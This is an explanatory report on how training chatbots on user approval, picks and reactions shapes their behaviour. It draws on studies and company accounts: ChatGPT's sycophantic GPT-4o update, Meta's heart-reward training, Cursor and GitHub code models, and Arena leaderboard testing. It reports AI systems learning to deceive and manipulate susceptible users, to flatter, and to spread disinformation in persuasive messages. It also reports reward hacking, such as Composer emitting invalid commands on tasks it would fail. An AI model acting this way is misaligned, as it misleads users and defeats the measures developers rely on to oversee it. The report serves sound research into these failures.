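An example with invented numbers shows why 2% can be enough. Out of 10,000 users, encouraging everyone would please 200 and annoy 9,800. Encouraging only the 200 would annoy nobody, but the chatbot needs a fairly reliable clue to who they are. If a clue appears in 90% of their profiles and 1% of the others, acting on it would please 180 people and annoy 98, which improves the ratings. If it appears in 5% of the others, acting on it would annoy 490 people and lower the ratings.

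A company could easily miss this behavior. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find, on average, about two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

### What safety data and filters changed

Williams and colleagues tried adding examples of human judgments about which answers are helpful and safe. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests had mostly missed the problem even without the added examples. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before training.

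The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. Training with a filter favors behavior that pleases users and gets past the filter, which can make the remaining manipulation harder to spot.

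In the therapy setting, the filter removed many of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This doesn't settle whether the model was deliberately deceiving anyone, because its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its reply.

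### Messages that win over a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies a setup closer to users choosing between answers. The researchers had two models, Qwen and Llama, write pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the two messages and picked one. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

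The table shows the results of text feedback.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

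"False content" here means what GPT-4o judged to be misrepresentation of the product in the sales task or disinformation in the other two. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention it. In another, it changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

In El and Zou's experiment, simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The abstract reports this as a 6.3% increase in sales, although there were no real sales, alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These are the experiment's best-known figures, but they come from different training methods. The 6.3% comes from the simpler method, with which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from text feedback.

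The abstract's election figures come from two different models. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's result, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric are Qwen's. Llama's increases were 26.2% in disinformation and 8.5% in populist rhetoric. The social media figures both come from Qwen, whose posts won 57.5% of comparisons while disinformation rose by 188.6%.

Percentage increases also make rare problems look larger. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two rounds it found misrepresentation in 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the evidence of a change is weak. The evidence for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, because the share with disinformation nearly tripled and hardly varied between rounds of grading.

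It is also unclear how much of the change came from the audience's choices. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading even though customers liked them hardly any better. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the original ones. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen messages as well would show whether training a model on its own writing makes it less accurate regardless of what the audience prefers.

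### Are simulated audiences more gullible than people?

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. On average, the trained models won at least as many comparisons as before in sales and elections, and almost as many in social media. But election disinformation no longer rose on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales still rose (by 18%), as did populist rhetoric (by 19%). The way researchers describe the audience therefore affects what a model learns.

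The researchers also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama model and one by the model trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated customers' 55.9%.

This confirms that the trained model's pitches appealed to people, but not that people fell for false claims. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won, the win rate would have risen by only about 1.3 percentage points, so most of the added appeal must have come from something other than misrepresentation. El and Zou point out that real users can use outside knowledge and might penalize invented details.

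Simulated users can also be harder to fool than real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared the two at points in real conversations where a chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's view. After a challenge, one GPT-based simulator disputed 21% of the chatbot's correct statements and 49% of its incorrect ones. Real users who replied disputed 19% and 24%. People would often have accepted or ignored errors that this simulator would have disputed. Other simulators behaved differently, so a researcher would need to test each one.

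A more serious concern is that simulated audiences respond to different features of an argument than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that language models' judgments about which arguments change minds matched people's only slightly, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. New content and assertive language influenced people more, while formatting and how closely an argument matched the topic influenced the models more.

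The simulations are therefore better evidence that models learn whatever earns approval than evidence about which tricks would work on people. Williams and colleagues argue that their results hold even if only a small minority of users behave like the simulated ones, provided the model can recognize them. This is a fair reply for the therapy setting, where they tested it, but they didn't test it in the other three settings.

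### Choosing the replies that change real people's minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for a particular position. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

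Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later experiments, the chatbot used best-of-N at each turn, generating at least 12 candidate replies and sending the one with the largest predicted effect.

Two open Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average without this selection. Selection added 2.3 points, or about a third. For models from leading companies, it added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest that this is because those models' candidate replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose between.

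Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect on how much they changed people's opinions. A company that trains on its most persuasive conversations may therefore gain less persuasiveness than one that scores several replies and sends the best.

Selection also made the Llama models less accurate. The share of their factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The fact-checking model's ratings closely followed those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The drop in accuracy was small, but the change in opinion was fairly small too.

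Other ways of making chatbots persuasive reduced their accuracy more. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and selection, the chatbots moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

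Some of the influence lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

### Is this just giving people good reasons?

Changing someone's mind with good reasons helps them, and some of the persuasion in these experiments seems to be of that kind. Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and less persuasive when they used some techniques that appeal to people's values or identity. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion.

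The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, among chatbots that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, so they are closer to inaccuracy than to deception as defined above.

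But a false claim isn't a good reason for someone to change their mind, even if the chatbot could have persuaded them without it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and during them participants usually had no way to tell which claims were false.

The reward model's choices added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain in persuasion. This estimate is rough, because the 0.3 comes from comparing different instructions, but it suggests that the chosen replies were also more persuasive for other reasons, which could be better arguments or more manipulative ones.

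Hiding the purpose of a conversation is one sign of manipulation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 people in the UK a chatbot with the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, including an instruction not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points, but by only 6.3 points when people saw these instructions beforehand.

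About half of the influence therefore disappeared once people knew the purpose. People sensibly give less weight to one-sided arguments when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so this half wasn't necessarily manipulation. But they couldn't make that adjustment while the purpose was hidden.

### Liking an answer and being moved by it

The reward model in these political experiments predicted changes of opinion, whereas a user's choice in ChatGPT records which answer they prefer. People may prefer answers that don't change their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but chatbots that disagreed with them changed their opinions more. This may be partly because people who already agreed with a chatbot had less room to move toward its view.

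Users' choices between chatbot answers should therefore favor agreement more directly than persuasion. But agreement can still influence people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people became more convinced they were right in a conflict after talking with a chatbot that affirmed what they had done.

Changing opinions is also different from changing behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on opinions and on actions such as signing a petition. The more people felt they had learned, the more their opinions changed, but how much they felt they had learned didn't predict what they did. A company could end up with a different chatbot depending on whether it selected replies for approval, changed opinions or completed purchases.

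Purchases are an obvious thing for a company to measure, and a chatbot can strongly influence them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so those books were no better than the others on average. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

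| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% |
| chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| chatbot told to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% |

Listing sponsored books first in a chat made little difference, so the large effect came from what the chatbot wrote. When it promoted books without a warning, only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias.

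The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. They praised sponsored books enthusiastically and added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats. This is manipulation without much deception, because readers could take a caveat as honest advice when the chatbot had included it to steer them toward a sponsored book.

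However, the stakes were low, and most participants in every group exchanged their book for a dollar. People who care so little about which book they get are probably easier to steer than people spending their own money. Participants who had chosen after active persuasion kept their books about as often as the others, which suggests that they were no less happy with their choice. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, about one in seven of those who had kept a book took the dollar instead.

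Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to promote certain books and did not train them on sales. If a company selected or trained replies based on what customers bought, that process would favor the same one-sided caveats without anyone asking for them, as long as they kept increasing sales. This is an inference, but El and Zou's experiment supports part of it, because real people preferred pitches from a model trained only on simulated customers' choices.

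## What happened when companies trained on their users' reactions?

Companies that trained on their users' reactions usually got more of those reactions. In most published cases they also got unwanted behavior, such as flattery, needless goodbyes and avoidance of difficult tasks. It is often hard to tell how much of this came from the users' reactions, because the companies changed several things at once.

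Few of the reactions were choices between two answers, so these cases are only a partial guide to what training on picks would do.

| Product | Users' reactions | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | thumbs up and down | reward in training |
| ChatGPT | thumbs, side-by-side picks, return visits | deciding what to release |
| Meta AI | heart emojis | reward in training |
| Meta's AI characters | thumbs up, continued conversations | selecting training examples |
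| Cursor | accepted suggestions, edits that stay in the code | reward in training |
| GitHub Copilot | accepted and hidden suggestions | deciding what to release |

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

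The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

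A change in weights can suddenly make a model flattering, even if users like flattery no more than before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs ratings add 3. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and the thumbs ratings for 30%, the answer loses half a point overall (−1.4 + 0.9), and training makes flattery rarer. If each counts for half, the answer gains half a point (−1 + 1.5), and training makes flattery more common.

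In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision to release the update. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and OpenAI picked the few that scored best on intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. Users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

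The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers found the model slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

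The trial with users was a poor substitute for such a test because it measured what users liked, and OpenAI had already trained the model partly on that. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on every such measure, including side-by-side picks, so those picks probably helped a flattering model get released.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It isn't clear why the public reaction was so different from the trial. Flattery may be pleasant in one reply but irritating after a few days, which would fit OpenAI's explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Or those who complained may have been a minority whose dislike hardly affected the averages.

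By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring GG, a version from late March. The rollback took about a day.

GG was flattering too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. But GG was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

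This makes it harder to blame the thumbs ratings alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause: giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. But if OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a reward in HH, that reward can't explain why GG was already flattering. GG may have learned from users' ratings in some other way, since OpenAI's first statement describes them as a regular part of how it teaches its models. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison between HH and a version trained without thumbs ratings.

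The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy is likely when the same person writes the request and judges the answer. Someone who wrote a business plan has more reason to want it praised than a paid rater does.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when trials with users look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it still tracks whether people return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

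Return visits are weak evidence that a chatbot helps its users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company can't assume that it helps its most frequent users most.

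The pressure to please users also continued. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Some users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

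The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that a chatbot's manner can have serious consequences, but they don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had not trained on thumbs ratings.

Legal action may reveal more evidence. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on topics including sycophancy and user retention. Eight states have sued the company over ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

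### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta has published a more controlled test. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on these hearts and used it to train new versions of the chatbot.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that better replies made people stay.

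Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The reward model was trained on a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts. Collecting that many hearts would take about 100 million replies at that rate. Any reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if it was a good reply to someone who never uses emojis.

The reward model predicted hearts well. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns them down.

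Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also learned from two reward models trained on expert raters' judgments, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). Randomly chosen groups of users tried the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
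|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The smaller increase has a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every reply as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

Training on heart reactions mainly changed the chatbot's tone. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies stayed about the same length because the researchers had kept the reward model from strongly favoring long ones.

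The chatbot said goodbye more often after training because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The trained chatbot sometimes answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

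However, the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" still received twice the average, the additional "bye" replies would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which many users may have enjoyed.

The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The score comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary, so a 16% lower score doesn't mean the answers were 16% less useful. Hearts and helpfulness were also positively correlated, so pleasing users didn't generally require worse answers. Han and colleagues think that training for hearts took up some of the training that would otherwise have gone toward improving helpfulness and safety. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions.

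The version that raised hearts the most, by 28%, also had the largest drop in helpfulness and the strangest goodbyes. The researchers were therefore too generous when they wrote in the paper's introduction that the models stayed helpful and safe. They thought the version with a weight of 0.1 had the better balance.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than the ChatGPT episode because only the weight on hearts differed. The reason for choosing hearts was to bring people back more often, but the published results don't show whether the new versions did.

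### Meta's AI characters

Meta relied less on users' reactions for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. Meta judged these eight by how often people used the characters during a test week and, among people who used them at all, by how much they used them. Seven of the eight did better on both measures than the model they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in how often people used the characters and 19.4% in how much.

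Most of the reward in Meta's training came from paid raters, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs ratings and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used only continued conversations and thumbs-up, and only to help select replies as training examples. It kept them out of reinforcement learning, which can push a model much harder toward a high score.

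Nie and colleagues give several reasons for this. Users often don't rate a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so a reward model trained on these ratings scores long answers higher than questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The same pattern produced the goodbyes in Meta AI.

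Approval also varies by subject. For example, if users rate romantic role-play more generously than image requests, a reward model can predict the ratings by recognizing the subject, without learning what makes a good reply. A user who is already happy with the conversation may also approve of the latest reply regardless of its quality.

Paid raters did not prevent overoptimization either. In conversations from the public, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But people used the characters 2.9% less, though about as often (+0.05%). In conversations from internal testing, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

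It is unclear whether users' reactions contributed to this failure. The paper describes a reward model trained on raters' preferences, but it also cites version 12 as a reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning. Version 12 used emojis heavily, which the researchers saw as a fault. Emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 had also used many more of them, yet people used the characters 18.2% more.

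Meta now tries to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Keeping the better of two ordinary answers can give a win rate of up to 67%, so this limit allows only mild selection in each version. The next three versions stayed within it and did well, but one failure and three successes are too few to show that 65% is the right limit.

Reward models trained on raters' judgments also go out of date. When Meta tested them on preferences collected later in live chats, they were right 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the new preferences raised their accuracy to between 63% and 67%. Meta therefore had to keep paying for new judgments as the characters changed.

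Not all the gains came from training on preferences. Letting characters send pictures without being asked was the main reason people used version 10 2.1% more often. Reactions from the general public can hardly explain the model's drop on a hard math test, because it happened before the public launch. The Llama model it started from scored 68.0%, and the last version before the launch scored 50.5%.

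Using paid raters instead of users also doesn't change a company's goal. Meta asked its raters which reply was more engaging and judged the results by how much people used the characters. A character could do well on both measures just by being hard to stop talking to.

### Suggestions that programmers accept

Programmers' reactions are better evidence of whether an answer works, because programmers can run the code. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab on the suggestions that programmers accept and reject.

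In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores highest by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor can release a new version and collect reactions to it in about two hours, then use them for the next round of training.

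In September 2025, Cursor reported that its newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. That version was also 10.3% faster, which may have made users happier.

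Training also led to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Composer uses commands to do things like read files. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a low score on a difficult task by producing one. It learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

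Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept pushing the model to make fewer edits. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in a live product, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails them. This is convincing for failures that programmers can see, but a model rewarded when its edits last would also be rewarded for bugs that nobody noticed.

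GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. A programmer may accept the end of a line they were about to type anyway, but it saves them little work. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text remains in the code. Its custom model from 2025 increased that amount by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

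An early version of that model wrote too many comments, which are notes in the code for human readers. GitHub calls this reward hacking too. But GitHub says it rewarded the code's quality, relevance and helpfulness, and doesn't mention rewarding users' reactions, so the excess comments aren't good evidence against training on acceptance.

GitHub also has a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained the model behind this feature with another AI model as the judge, and it uses programmers' reactions to decide which versions to release. In the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the existing model. The table compares each released version with the one before it.

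| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The last column combines the changes in suggestions shown and in acceptance rate, assuming that the rate is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept. The November version had the largest increase in acceptance rate, but programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. It may still be the best version, since programmers had complained about too many interruptions. But a higher acceptance rate could mean either that a model has learned when not to offer a suggestion or that it has stopped attempting anything difficult.

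### Where the unwanted behavior came from

Flattery and a warm tone spread because many users like them. Nobody liked Composer's broken commands, which spread only because of how Cursor turned reactions into scores, so Cursor could solve that problem by correcting the score. But a company that wants less flattery has to give users less of something many of them like, and it may lose some of them.

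Training on users' reactions can make a model ask more or fewer clarifying questions, depending on how its answers are scored. Both versions of Meta AI trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Users rarely give a heart to a question, so asking one lowered the score. Cursor's Composer asked too many questions, because asking one avoided the risk of a bad edit, which would have lowered its score. We can't tell from either change how many questions users wanted.

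Some habits can spread even when they don't affect the reward model's scores. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in a conversation, which training can amplify. A company that finds more emojis after training on users' reactions therefore can't assume that users preferred them.

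### How the companies noticed

The companies mostly found these problems by looking at something other than the reaction they were trying to increase. OpenAI's testers talked to the model, and after the release users complained in public. Han and colleagues read Meta AI's replies and counted the goodbyes. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code, and GitHub listened to programmers who said the suggestions didn't meet their needs.

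Version 12 of Meta's characters was an exception, because a fall in use helped expose its problem. Usage was a helpful check there because the raters' reward model had started to give higher scores to replies that users found less engaging. HH would probably have passed the same check, because people came back to it more often.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it covers only problems that they noticed and chose to publish. A gradual increase in convincing mistakes would be much harder to find than goodbyes or missing edits, which are easy to count once someone thinks to do it.

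## What happens when votes decide between whole models?

When votes decide between whole models, companies can end up releasing models that suit the voters, even if nobody trains on the votes. Much of this happens in private, as when OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o that users had preferred in a trial. It is easier to see on public voting sites. The best-known site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, became a company named LMArena in 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026.

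### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a request and sees answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* explains that the models' names appear only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes in total.

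Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one score for each model instead of one for each answer, and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. Just counting wins would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents. On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of its comparisons, and one with a lead of 20 points should win 53%.

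The best models have similar scores. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), in *AI大模型周榜* (roughly, "Weekly ranking of large AI models"), reported that in mid-November the leading model had 1527 points and the seventh to tenth models had between 1501 and 1503. The leader would beat the tenth model only about 54% of the time.

### Choosing among versions of a model

When a company tests several finished versions of a model with voters and releases the one with the highest rating, it is selecting whole models instead of single answers. As with OpenAI's release tests, users then get all of the winning version's habits, including any flattery that helped it win.

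Choosing the highest-rated version is a form of best-of-N, and it favors versions with lucky ratings as well as those users prefer. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each rating has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated version will score about 20 points above average by luck alone. In the November ranking, 20 extra points would have moved the seventh-place model to second.

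A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. In August 2026, ITHome listed a margin of error of 6 points for a model with 17,799 votes. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,600 votes.

Now suppose the versions also differ in how much voters like them, with a spread of 10 points. The measured ratings then have a spread of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the winner appears about 28 points above average. Half of that lead is luck. If the winner got 1,600 votes in the test and gets another 14,400 after its release, the 14 points from luck shrink to 1.4 as the new votes come in. The other 14 points remain, along with whatever habits produced them.

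### Private tests

Arena has long let companies test unreleased models under code names. Under a March 2024 policy, LMSYS, the research organization that then ran the site, shared the results privately with each company, which could withdraw its model at any time (LMSYS, 2024).

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies used this option. In comparisons they collected between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 unreleased versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from university labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the site.

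*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that a company can inflate its rating by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the versions' ratings vary, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. The objection is a good one, because a gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a spread of about 65 points. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

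Luck alone is therefore probably worth 10 or 20 points. A much larger gain would require versions that voters really do like better.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies received 1052 and 1069 points, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company benefits from this noise if it can publish the higher score and hide the lower one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097 points, with nine models between them.

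In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena defended private testing in general, saying that if it helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing." But the version with the most votes is not always the best one. Expert reviewers found that Chatbot Arena's voters overlooked factual errors, and on moral and personal matters voters tended to prefer undeserved validation. Testing more versions helps a company find the one voters like most, even when they like it for those reasons.

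### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from the conversations. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every request the model receives. If another firm hosts the model, its developer may have to rely on public data or ask for a sample of up to 20%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Testing more versions brings in more data. Cohere's share of requests rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

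LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it said the paper had reported. The figures differ mostly because the researchers' lower one covers only fully open-source models. They estimated another 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts private, for a total of nearly 39%.

Old requests are useful because people repeat them. About 7% of the requests that Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

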